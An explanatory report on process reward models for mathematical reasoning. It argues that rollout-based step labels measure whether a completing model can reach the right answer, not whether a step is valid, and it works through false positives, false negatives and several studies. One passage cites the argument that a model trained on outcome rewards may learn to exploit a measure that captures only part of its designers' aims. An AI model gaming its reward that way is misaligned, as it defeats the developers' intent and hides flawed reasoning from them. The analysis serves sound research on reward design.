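# Step credit from rollouts: why it measures whether the policy can finish, not whether the step is correct

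## Steps, policies and two ways to judge a step

Large language models usually solve a mathematics or science problem by writing out intermediate steps before they give an answer. Developers train these models, and choose among their solutions, using a reward, a number that scores what the model wrote. The reward can depend on the final answer alone, or it can score every step. Human experts can score steps, but this is slow and expensive, so developers often let a model continue many times from a step and count how often it reaches the right answer. That count measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that step, but many people have read it as a measure of whether the step is correct.

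A small problem shows how the two can differ. Suppose a model is asked what a £40 train ticket costs after its price rises by 25% and then falls by 20%. The answer is £40, because 40 × 1.25 = 50 and 50 × 0.8 = 40. On one attempt the model correctly begins, "After the rise the ticket costs £50." It then calculates 20% of the original £40, subtracts that £8 from £50 and answers £42, which is wrong. On another attempt it begins, "A percentage rise and a percentage fall always cancel out." This is false (a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves the price 1% lower), but the model concludes from it that the ticket costs £40, which is right.

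The model that writes the steps is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action. Here the actions are *steps*, often single lines or paragraphs of the solution. A *prefix* is the problem plus all the steps written so far. A *rollout* is one sampled continuation from a prefix to a final answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls the model that writes the rollouts the *completer*. The completer may be the policy itself or another model. Since models sample their steps at random, two rollouts from the same prefix can end differently. After "the ticket costs £50", for example, one may arrive at £42 and the next at £40. *Final-answer checking* compares a rollout's answer with a known reference. A short program can do this for most mathematics problems, so it takes almost no effort.

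### Outcome reward and process reward

An outcome reward scores a whole solution by its final answer, while a process reward scores each step. A trained model that produces these scores is usually called an outcome reward model (ORM) or a process reward model (PRM).

The simplest reason to score steps is to find the mistake. A wrong answer to a twenty-step solution doesn't show which step went wrong, so a developer who trains on that answer alone faces the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which actions deserve praise or blame for a result. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that this gets worse as problems get harder. When most solutions contain an error, one more "wrong" label adds little information, whereas a label that marks where the error is also shows that the steps before it were fine.

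Step scores also matter when the final answer is right. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions by twelve open-weight models and mark the earliest error, if any, in each. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained an error on grade-school problems (the GSM8K dataset), 18.8% on the harder MATH dataset, and 51.8% on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. Newer models still make such errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. The 52% and 16% figures don't show a trend, because the two studies cover different subjects and use different rules for what counts as an error.

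How much this matters depends on what people do with the reasoning. A bad step may do no harm if the user needs only the answer and can check it easily. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) names debugging, education and tool-using agents as cases where one wrong intermediate step can do damage even if the final answer is correct. Lightman and colleagues argue on principle that rewarding steps humans endorse is safer than rewarding outcomes, because a model may learn to exploit an outcome measure that captures only part of what its designers wanted. Their experiments in mathematics did not test this claim.

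### Where the comparison began

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first broad comparison of the two kinds of supervision, on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained one version to imitate complete worked solutions and another only on its own solutions that had reached the right answer. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 22.3% and 23.5%. They differed more in "trace error", the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step, which was 11.4% for the version that imitated worked solutions and 19.8% for the one trained on outcomes. These trace figures are rough, and depending on whether one rater or both had to object, the first could be anywhere from 4.8% to 18.0% and the second from 7.9% to 31.7%.

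One of their examples is a real model output with a false step like the one about the train ticket. The problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The outcome-trained model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got 12, which is the right answer.

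However, Uesato and colleagues also found that when they trained an ORM only to predict whether the final answer would be correct, its scores for individual steps agreed with human judgements 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. On easy arithmetic, the simplest way to predict a right answer is apparently to check whether the steps are right. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might not be true in subjects where wrong steps often lead to right answers, and the Omni-MATH figure suggests that hard mathematics is such a subject.

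Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with more capable models, the harder MATH problems and far more human labels. When used to pick one solution from many samples, their PRM chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems, clearly beating both an ORM and a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different data, so this result alone could not show that step labels made the difference. In a smaller experiment, the large PRM replaced the human labellers, and all the small reward models were trained on the same solutions. Those trained on step labels again did better than those trained on outcome labels.

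The human labels from that project, released as PRM800K, became the standard reference for what a correct step is. Labellers marked each step of model-written solutions positive, neutral or negative. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one route. Under the instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify; a positive step is all of that and also makes progress towards the solution; everything else is negative. A positive label therefore means that the step is both correct and helpful. Elsewhere Lightman and colleagues describe neutral as the label for ambiguous cases, such as a poor suggestion that is "technically still valid". When they combined step scores into a score for the whole solution, counting neutral as positive worked best, which brings the score closer to measuring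 correctness alone.

Collection ran in two phases. In the first, which supplied about 5% of the data, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point, and the solution then continued from one of the acceptable ones. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made no progress. In the second phase, the researchers generated whole solutions in advance and mostly showed labellers those with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. They retrained the PRM between rounds. Labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a 30-question screening test, and they answered further hidden test questions as they worked. The raw collection holds 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions, and about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained after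 filtering. Only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions reach a correct answer, yet 74.1% of the labelled steps are correct, largely because labellers stopped at the first negative step.

### Step validity and the first error

A step is *valid* if it is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Validity depends on the written argument, not on which policy continues from it. For example, the step "a percentage rise and a percentage fall always cancel out" is false whether the policy is strong or weak.

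Human labels of validity are the best available standard for checking rollout scores, but they are noisy. Annotators need rules for awkward cases, and the rules differ between studies. Zheng and colleagues count a missing condition or a missing necessary justification as an error. Yeadon and colleagues do not treat a plausible claim as false merely because the solution leaves out its proof. They also separate errors from exploration: a model that tries an approach and drops it as inadequate has made no error, unless it asserted something false along the way. Even with such rules, annotators agree much more often on whether a solution contains an error than on where the error is. In the pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on the first question, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level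 mathematics, required three of at most five to agree, and discarded about 30% of the solutions.

Most datasets stop labelling at the first error because, as Zheng and colleagues explain, it is unclear whether the steps after it should count as correct. If a step finds x = 2 when x is really 3, and the next steps do flawless algebra with x = 2, those steps follow from what came before but their results are false. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) adds the reverse case, in which a solution that has already gone wrong uses a bad procedure and happens to land on the right number. Projects differ in how they treat the steps after the first error. Uesato and colleagues marked every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, deleted the later steps from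 their training data. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, label the prefix instead of the step, so a prefix becomes wrong when an error enters it and every extension of it stays wrong.

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake for more practical reasons, to keep the comparison between the two methods simple and the labelling effort similar. An outcome label and a full set of step labels give the same information about a correct solution. If the solution is incorrect, step labels up to the first mistake add only the location of that mistake.

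The convention fits badly with models that correct themselves. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object that a later step can repair an earlier one, and that PRM800K has no labels for anything after the first error. They treat each prefix as valid or invalid, and estimate for each new step the probability that it breaks a valid prefix and the probability that it repairs an invalid one. Suppose the model with the false rule about percentages went on, "No, that fails for 10% up and 10% down, so work it out: £50, then £40." The weakest-link rule, taken literally, would still count the prefix as wrong. Gan and colleagues would call it valid again, which seems more accurate, since the argument no longer rests on the false claim. The first error is still useful for marking where a written argument first becomes unsound, but it is a poor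 guide to the state of a long solution in which the model often corrects itself.

### Step value and advantage

The other way to judge a step looks forward. The *step value* is the probability that a given completer reaches the right final answer from the prefix that ends in that step:

V(prefix) = P(right final answer | prefix, completer)

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, describe this in reinforcement learning terms, with the prefix as the state, the next step as the action and the probability of later success as the value. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines how good a step is as the same probability. This value depends on the completer, so the same prefix can have different values for different models. The value is called the completer's *completion rate* if the prefix contains no error and its *recovery rate* if it does.

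A high value may owe little to the latest step, because the prefix may have been promising already. The *advantage* of a step removes that inheritance by subtracting the value before the step from the value after it:

A(step) = V(prefix with the step) − V(prefix without it)

In the train ticket problem, suppose that 50% of the completer's rollouts from the bare problem end in the answer £40, and that 75% do after the step "the ticket costs £50". After the false step "a percentage rise and a percentage fall always cancel out", 95% do, because little remains except to write down the original price. The true step then has an advantage of 0.25 and the false step an advantage of 0.45. Both numbers are accurate, but a trainer who used either the value or the advantage as a test of truth would prefer the false step.

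### Valid, useful, finishable

In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) sort the criteria in the literature and treat validity and utility as independent, so a step can have either without the other. They find that "utility" is used in two ways. A useful step can mean one that is part of a correct solution, or one from which a model is likely to succeed. Separating these meanings gives three properties. A step may be *valid*; it may be *useful*, meaning that it contributes something a correct solution needs; and it may be *finishable* by a particular policy, meaning that the policy has a good chance of reaching the right answer from there.

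The number game 24, which Lee and Hockenmaier use as an example, shows how a step can be valid without being useful. The player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 5, 6 and 7, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is valid and useful, because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The step 4 + 5 = 9 is also valid, but it leaves 9, 6 and 7, which cannot make 24, so the player must undo it. Uesato and colleagues' annotators would have been expected to mark this step as a major mistake, because their instructions covered both false statements and steps that a solver would have to undo to reach the answer. Their labels, like those of PRM800K, therefore measure something slightly different from validity.

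Restating the question is also valid, but it makes no progress. Setlur and colleagues point out that a strong model will succeed equally often before and after such a step, so the step's value is high and its advantage is about zero. What counts as useful is partly a matter of taste. The grading prompt in *SCOPE-RL* (2026) separates redundant steps from "mechanical" ones such as expanding algebra, and reserves "useful" for steps that contribute an idea. But the algebra still has to be expanded, and a policy that often makes mistakes there is considerably more likely to succeed once that step is done correctly.

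A step can also be valid and useful even if the policy can't finish from it. To find the area under the bell curve e^(−x²), the standard trick is to square the integral and switch to polar coordinates. For a model that handles the change of variables well, that step nearly solves the problem. A weak model may do better from a clumsier start, or fail from any start. Tyrion's two days in a day is the opposite case, a step that is false and contributes nothing but did not stop the model from finishing. Lee and Hockenmaier call one way this happens shortcut reasoning, in which the model guesses the answer directly from the question while the written steps go wrong.

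Researchers use the name "process reward model" (PRM) for both kinds of model. Zhang and colleagues reserve it for a model that judges whether the current step is correct, and use "value model" for one that predicts future success. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that other researchers use the name for models that behave like value functions. Wang and colleagues did so in *Math-Shepherd*. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, estimated that potential with rollouts, and trained a PRM on the estimates.

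## How rollouts produce step labels, and the two errors they make

*Math-Shepherd* defends scoring a step by its potential on the grounds that people reason in order to reach a well-founded answer, so a step that can lead to one is a good step. The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs such as AlphaGo use to rate a position by exploring how the game might continue from it. It suits Go very well, because a player who knows the chance of winning after each move needs to know little else. But a step in a mathematical argument can be false, whereas a legal move in Go can only be strong or weak.

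### The labelling procedure

The procedure needs problems with known answers, but nobody has to read the steps. The *Math-Shepherd* team trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training problems, sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model and threw out the duplicates. About 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems remained. The team cut each solution into steps and then, for every step:

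1. gave the completer the prefix ending in that step;
2. sampled N rollouts from it (for the main dataset N was 8 and the completer was LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model);
3. compared each rollout's final answer with the reference answer;
4. turned the N results into one label.

The label can take two forms. A *hard label* is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A *soft label* is the share of rollouts that reach it. If six of eight rollouts from "After the rise the ticket costs £50" reach the right answer, £40, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.75.

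The team trained its PRM on hard labels, mostly for convenience, because a language model can then learn to output one of two special tokens. The paper describes these tokens as "has potential" and "no potential", which is exactly what the labels mean, and renaming them "correct" and "incorrect" causes confusion.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), at Google and the University of California, San Diego, independently developed the same method in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*. They call it model-induced process supervision, or MiPS, and train on soft labels. They sampled 32 rollouts per step on GSM8K and 8 on MATH. They also applied the method to short Python programs, treating each line of code as a step and using hidden test cases instead of a reference answer. In their experiments, the model that wrote a solution also generated its rollouts.

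Labelling steps with rollouts takes a lot of computing. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) used roughly 23,000 A100 GPU-hours to label about a million steps, running eight rollouts per step with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes long solutions.

### Two errors

A *false negative* is a valid step labelled wrong because the completer makes some later mistake in every rollout. A *false positive* is an invalid step labelled right because the completer reaches the correct answer in spite of it. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, give an example where the sixth step contains an obvious error, and the completer repairs it and finishes correctly. The completer can also ignore the bad step and start again, or make a second mistake that cancels the first. Final-answer checking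 counts all of these as successes. Oddly, when the completer openly corrects a step, that step gets credit for an answer the completer reached by rejecting it. Yang and colleagues expect such corrections to be more common with models that reflect at length on their own work.

The size of both errors follows from the completion rate c, the recovery rate r and the number of rollouts, written K here. A single rollout from a valid step fails with probability 1 − c. The rollouts are independent samples, so all K of them fail with probability (1 − c)^K, and the hard label is 1 in every other case. The same argument applies to an invalid step with r in place of c:

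P(hard label 1 | valid step) = 1 − (1 − c)^K

P(hard label 1 | invalid step) = 1 − (1 − r)^K

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for a single success probability, without separating valid steps from invalid ones. The separation matters because it gives one pass rate for valid steps and another for invalid steps, and both rise with K.

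On a hard problem, the completer might succeed 10% of the time from a valid step and 5% of the time from an invalid one.

| Rollouts (K) | Valid step gets label 1 | Invalid step gets label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 8 rollouts, the procedure marks 43% of valid steps wrong (false negatives) and 34% of invalid steps right (false positives). With 32 rollouts, false negatives fall to 3%, but false positives rise to 81%. With 128 rollouts, almost every step gets the label 1, so the labels carry hardly any information about validity.

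With more rollouts, the hard label becomes a better measure of whether the completer can ever reach the right answer from this prefix. As a measure of validity, the label is then biased, and more sampling doesn't remove that bias as it would remove noise. More rollouts also make the label 0 stronger evidence that a step is invalid, and the label 1 weaker evidence that it is valid. Suppose that half the steps in a dataset are valid. Going from 8 rollouts to 32 lowers the share of valid steps from 39% to 15% among those labeled 0, and from 63% to 55% among those labeled 1.

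These figures assume that every valid step has the same completion rate, but in real data the rates vary. If half of the valid steps had a completion rate of 0.20 and the other half had a rate of 0, the average would still be 0.10, but 32 rollouts would give the label 1 to only half of the valid steps. More sampling removes a false negative only if the completer has some chance of finishing from that step. Similarly, an error that the completer can never recover from keeps the label 0 however many rollouts a developer runs.

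The error rates probably also change over the course of a solution. After an early step, the completer still has most of the work to do, so it has more chances to fail from a valid prefix and to repair an invalid one. Wang and colleagues (MiPS) found that in most of their experiments, the trained model chose worse solutions when they counted its scores for the earliest steps. They suspect that the labels for those steps are less accurate, but they did not compare them with human labels.

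Li and colleagues studied a dataset of reasoning about images that has 3.17 million steps with 16 rollouts each. Only 3.57% of the steps have the hard label 0. This may be largely because the problems are easy for the completer, whose average success rate per step is 86%. But label 0 would also be rare if errors were common and easy to repair, since an invalid step with a recovery rate of 0.25 gets the label 1 with probability 0.99. Li and colleagues worry about steps from which only one or two of the 16 rollouts succeeded, and call them "pseudo-positives". They formally define a pseudo-positive as a step with the label 1 whose true success probability is below some threshold. This definition would include a valid step on a very hard problem and exclude an invalid step that the completer nearly always repairs.

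### How accurate were the labels?

The *Math-Shepherd* researchers hand-labelled 160 steps from GSM8K training problems to check their method. With a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model as the completer, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time at N = 4. Agreement fell as N increased further, which the researchers attributed to false positives.

The formulas predict a curve of this shape. With the rates in the table and equal numbers of valid and invalid steps, accuracy rises to about 63% at 13 rollouts, then falls back towards 50%, the accuracy of marking every step correct. The peak comes earlier when the completer is strong, because a few rollouts are enough to mark nearly all the valid steps correct, and further rollouts only add chances to recover from invalid ones. A peak at N = 4 is therefore plausible for a large model on grade-school problems.

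Accuracy depends just as much on the mix of steps. If 90% of the steps are valid, accuracy in the same example rises until about 54 rollouts, when it reaches 90%. By then 94% of the invalid steps get the label 1, so the labels catch almost no errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would think they had improved. The 86% figure would be more informative if the paper also reported accuracy separately for valid and invalid steps.

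The check has other limits. With only 160 steps, sampling error alone puts a margin of about five percentage points either side of the 86%. The check also used a different completer from the main dataset, which LLemma-7B labelled with eight rollouts, and well over half of the solutions in that dataset were for the harder MATH problems. Labels from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 were nearly as accurate, at 85%, and clearly better than those from older automatic methods, which compared each step with the steps of a reference solution and were between 61% and 76% accurate. The method therefore clearly improved on earlier ones, at least on easy problems. Its accuracy elsewhere depends heavily on the completer. Yang and colleagues found that even two completers of similar size gave the same hard label to only 79% of steps.

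The team also tried a completer whose training data left out the questions in the check. Its labels were much further from the human ones, and the paper concludes that a completer should be trained on the questions beforehand. This is sensible for reducing false negatives, but a model that has learned the answer to a question may also be able to produce it after a false step, which could raise the recovery rate.

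### Soft labels

Soft labels do not saturate. As Li and colleagues explain, the expected soft label equals the true success probability V for any number of rollouts K, and its variance is V(1 − V)/K. In the worked example, the soft label averages 0.10 for the valid step and 0.05 for the invalid step, with either 8 or 32 rollouts. Extra rollouts bring the estimates closer to these values, and the standard deviation for the valid step falls from 0.11 with 8 rollouts to 0.05 with 32.

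The target is still the step value. Anyone who reads a soft label as the probability that a step is correct would conclude that a valid step labeled 0.10 is almost certainly wrong. According to the MiPS group, soft labels underestimate the accuracy of steps because the completer is imperfect, while hard labels overestimate it.

Soft labels could instead be used only to rank steps. With 8 rollouts per step, the valid step in the example gets a higher soft label than the invalid one 43% of the time, the same label 40% of the time, and a lower one 17% of the time. With 128 rollouts, the valid step ranks higher about nine times in ten. More sampling helps a lot here, but only because the completion rate is higher than the recovery rate. In the train ticket problem, the recovery rate is higher. Both steps almost always get a hard label of 1, and the soft labels converge on 0.75 for the true step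 and 0.95 for the false one, so with unlimited rollouts the false step would always rank higher.

Even if false steps never get higher soft labels than true steps on the same problem, a false step on an easy problem may well get a higher label than a true step on a hard one, and a PRM is trained on both.

In the GSM8K check, soft labels moved steadily closer to the human labels as N increased, but hard labels did not. This result fits the formulas for a strong completer on easy problems, where the value of a valid step is close to 1 and the main defect of a soft label is noise. It is weaker evidence about hard problems, where valid steps can have low values. Requiring more successes for a hard label, say three instead of one, is a compromise between the two kinds of label. It reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

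### Searching for the first error

Finding the first error in a solution doesn't require testing every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, a method that uses binary search instead. It starts with a solution whose final answer is wrong and runs rollouts from the midpoint. If any rollout succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none succeeds, it searches the first half. It repeats this process until one step remains. In the paper's illustration, a quarter of the rollouts succeed from step 4, half from step 6 and none from step 7, so the search identifies step 7 as the first error after three tests.

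A solution of M steps then needs about log₂ M tests instead of M. OmegaPRM also stores all the rollouts in a tree, so that a failed rollout can become the next solution to search. It gives priority to wrong rollouts that start from prefixes with a high success rate, since the model should have avoided the mistakes in those. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million data points this way, against 200,000 from testing every step. Binary search can account for only part of this 75-fold increase, because dividing a solution into 16 pieces, as they aimed to do, takes four tests instead of sixteen. On the same 800 wrong solutions of about ten steps each, Sun and colleagues needed 2,620 tests with binary search and 4,204 with step-by-step search.

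Luo and colleagues state that the search assumes "no false positives or negatives". Each test decides which half to discard, and the search never goes back, so a single misleading result can discard the half that contains the first error. Suppose the first error in an eight-step solution is at step 3, the completion rate before it is 0.10, and the recovery rate after it is 0.05. The search tests step 4, then step 2, then step 3. It finds the error only if no rollouts from step 4 succeed, at least one from step 2 succeeds, and none from step 3 succeed. With 8 rollouts per test, the probability of this is 0.66 × 0.57 × 0.66, or 25%. With 32 rollouts per test, it is 0.19 × 0.97 × 0.19, or 4%.

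With 32 rollouts, the search usually fails at the first test, because the completer recovers at least once from step 4 and the search then treats steps 1 to 4 as correct. It goes on to search steps 5 to 8 and always picks one of them as the error. If the recovery rate stayed at 0.05 to the end, it would pick the last step about half the time. In practice, the completer has less room to repair anything as the end approaches, so the search would often pick an earlier step, around the point where recovery becomes unlikely. According to Sun and colleagues, the usual practice is then to label every step before the supposed error as correct and every step after it as incorrect, which would give the real error a positive label too.

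The logic of the search is sound if the aim is to learn about step value. A completer that can succeed from step 6 can also succeed from step 4, provided it has some chance of writing steps 5 and 6 itself. So success from a later step shows that every earlier prefix has a value above zero, though those prefixes may still contain errors.

Luo and colleagues traced false negatives in their labels to questions that are too hard for the model and false positives to questions that are too easy. To try to reduce both, they sampled 32 solutions to each of 12,000 training questions and dropped the questions with no right answers or no wrong ones. This removes the extremes, but a question that the model solves only 5% of the time still has an 81% chance of being kept, and one that it solves 90% of the time has a 97% chance. The filter also works on whole questions, whereas the chance of recovery depends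 on the particular error. On the same question, a completer may have very different chances of recovering from an arithmetic slip and from a false theorem.

### Two scored solutions

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) print two solutions chosen to illustrate the errors. The score beside each step, on a scale of 0 to 100, is the prediction of a PRM they trained on hard labels from eight rollouts per step. The rollout labels themselves do not appear.

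One problem asks for 2121 − 212 in base 3. The solution converts both numbers to decimal, subtracts, and converts back, which gives the right answer, 1202 in base 3. The PRM scored the conversion of the first number at 90.8, but the conversion of the second, from 212 in base 3 to 23, at only 40.3. The 23 is correct, because 2 × 9 + 1 × 3 + 2 = 23, and Xie and colleagues present the step as a false negative. However, the printed working has "+ 1" where "+ 2" should be, then continues with the right number, and a strict human marker might also have objected to that slip.

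The other problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly divides by 3 and then by 7, which leaves 481. It treats 481 as prime and concludes that the answer is 3 + 481 = 484. But 481 is 13 × 37, so the largest prime factor is 37 and the answer is 40. The PRM gave the step with the false claim a score of 88.9, barely lower than the score for the correct division before it. A completer could easily recover here by checking whether 481 is prime before adding.

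Xie and colleagues also trained a second PRM after changing the labels. They used another language model to find the rollouts that reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step in question, and counted those rollouts as failures. The new PRM scored the claim about 481 at 42.6, which supports the view that recoveries had inflated the original score. It also scored the base-3 conversion at 90.6, up from 40.3, which is harder to explain because the change can only turn successes into failures and so cannot have corrected any false negative labels. The first PRM's low score for the conversion may have had as much to do with how it generalised from its training data as with the labels of similar steps.

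## How the errors change with the strength of the completing model

A stronger completer produces fewer false negatives because it can finish from more of the valid steps, but it also produces more false positives because it can recover from more of the invalid ones. If the completer is so weak that it never solves the problem, every step has a value of 0, and if it can always solve the problem from scratch and is free to ignore the existing steps, every step has a value of 1. In both cases the labels carry no information about validity, and extra rollouts can't add any.

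*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a highly capable model may reach the right answer to a very simple problem after any mistake, and that a weak model will rarely solve an olympiad problem, whatever prefix it is given. It concludes that labels are best when the completing model's ability matches the problem's difficulty.

A rough formula shows why the gap between completion and recovery rates can be small for both weak and very strong completers. Suppose a completer finishes correctly from a valid prefix with probability c. After an error, it detects the mistake with probability d and then finishes with the same probability c; otherwise it fails. Its recovery rate is d × c, so the gap is c × (1 − d). The gap is 0.09 for a weak model with c = 0.1 and d = 0.1, 0.56 for a better one with c = 0.8 and d = 0.3, and about 0.05 for a very strong one with c = 0.98 and d = 0.95. These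 numbers are invented, but any completer that detects nearly every mistake will have a small gap. Being better at finishing doesn't shrink the gap by itself, and a completer with c = 1 and d = 0 would separate valid from invalid steps perfectly. But models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at detecting mistakes.

### Errors placed too early and too late

Ding and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 3,400 human-labelled solutions of ProcessBench. They used two general Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion, as completers. Each completer wrote eight rollouts per step. The researchers took the first step from which none succeeded as the first error and compared its position with the one the human experts had marked. Each completer also attempted every problem 16 times from scratch. The researchers called its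 share of right answers its "self-confidence" on that problem, which this report calls the value of the bare problem.

Errors placed too early were concentrated on problems the completer rarely solved, as the formulas predict. The completer has to succeed at least once from every valid step before the real error, or a valid step is marked wrong. With a completion rate of 0.2, all eight rollouts from a valid step fail 17% of the time. If five valid steps come before the error, the chance that at least one of them is wrongly marked as the error is 60%. With a completion rate of 0.5, that chance is 2%.

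The labels place an error too late if even one of the eight rollouts recovers from it. If each rollout has a 0.25 chance of recovering, this happens 90% of the time. For the stronger Qwen model, these late placements were concentrated on problems it usually solved, which Ding and colleagues attribute to its greater ability to correct mistakes. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they were spread more evenly over easy and hard problems. On problems that a completer solved at least three times in four, the misplaced errors mostly fell shortly after the real one. Apparently the completer can repair the first mistake but fails once a few more have followed.

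The overall noise ratio of the plain rollout labels was 56.2% for the Llama model and 51.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. This measure is strict and counts an error placed one step off as noise. The stronger completer seems to have changed the kind of mistake more than the number.

Ding and colleagues also found that the labels were cleanest on problems with high self-confidence, and they prefer such problems for building training data. The labels may be cleaner partly because easy problems probably have more error-free solutions, all of which a completer labels correctly if it succeeds from every prefix.

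### Do larger completers label better?

In a check on GSM8K, *Math-Shepherd* found that larger completers produced rollout labels closer to human labels. It compared completers of different sizes, all trained on the same enlarged set of worked problems, and measured closeness by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong labels. In hard-label accuracy, however, the difference was small: the 70-billion-parameter model labelled only one or two more of the 160 steps correctly than the 13-billion one.

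Xie and colleagues found no such pattern when they ran seven Qwen2.5 completers on solutions from the PRM800K test set. They scored the hard labels by accuracy and by F1, which combines the share of a class that the labeller finds with the share of steps it assigns to that class that belong there. The first two number columns below are theirs, and the last two, calculated from them, give each group as a share of all steps.

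| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | Invalid steps labelled wrong | Valid steps labelled right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.646 | 0.674 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.521 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.551 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
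| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.631 | 0.549 | 0.22 | 0.41 |

The arithmetic assumes that F1 measures how well the labels catch invalid steps. The share of all steps that are invalid and labelled as invalid is then F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1)). The assumption is very probably right. Xie and colleagues' filter for openly corrected rollouts can only turn successes into failures, and it raised F1 by more than would be possible if F1 measured how well the labels identify valid steps.

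The smallest model has the highest F1, and its labels flagged nearly twice as many errors as those of the general 7-billion-parameter model. But it also failed to reach the correct answer from many more of the valid steps. The general models' labels passed more steps, both valid and invalid, so the accuracies differ much less than the F1 scores.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of model size, because the mathematics models and the general models were trained differently. Within each family, the trend is unclear. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters lowered F1 for the plain mathematics models but raised it for the instruction-tuned ones. Among the general models, F1 rose slightly from 7 to 14 billion and stayed flat up to 32 billion.

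The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. A stronger completer can produce better soft labels but worse hard labels. Suppose the completion rate rises from 0.5 to 0.95 and the recovery rate from 0.1 to 0.3. The gap between the average soft labels of valid and invalid steps widens from 0.4 to 0.65. But with eight rollouts, valid steps get the hard label 1 almost every time in both cases, while the share of invalid steps that get it rises from 57% to 94%. The larger model could therefore do better than the smaller one on a cross-entropy comparison that includes soft labels, but worse on an F1 score for hard labels.

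The studies may also have used completers at different levels of ability. Extra ability helps a completer that mainly fails from valid steps, but it can hurt once the completer recovers from most errors. One result in Xie and colleagues' data supports this. When they discounted rollouts that openly corrected the step being scored, F1 rose by 16 points for the general 7-billion-parameter model but by only 3 points for the smallest mathematics model, so much of the general model's low score came from recoveries. This explanation fits both studies, but a proper test would need to run completers of several sizes from one family on the same steps and measure pass rates separately for valid and invalid steps.

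### How often reasoning models recover

Recovery should matter most for *reasoning models*, which learn to write long solutions and to check and revise their work as they go. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) measured recovery in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, starting from correct solutions by nine open-weight reasoning models. They cut each solution at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and inserted a disturbance. Some disturbances were plausible but wrong next steps or made-up mathematical facts, written by another model. The original model then continued eight times. One of their measures counts a model as robust on a problem if at least one of the eight continuations reaches the right answer, which is the same rule used for a hard label.

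Stronger models recovered more often from wrong steps. On 326 logic problems, with one wrong step inserted 30% of the way through the reasoning, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same series was right 94% of the time, and QwQ-32B was right 99.8% of the time. With five wrong steps inserted, separated by paragraphs of the model's own reasoning, these figures fell to 46%, 85% and 99%. Even at 63%, eight rollouts would give an invalid step the hard label 1 more than 99.9% of the time if the rate were the same on every problem.

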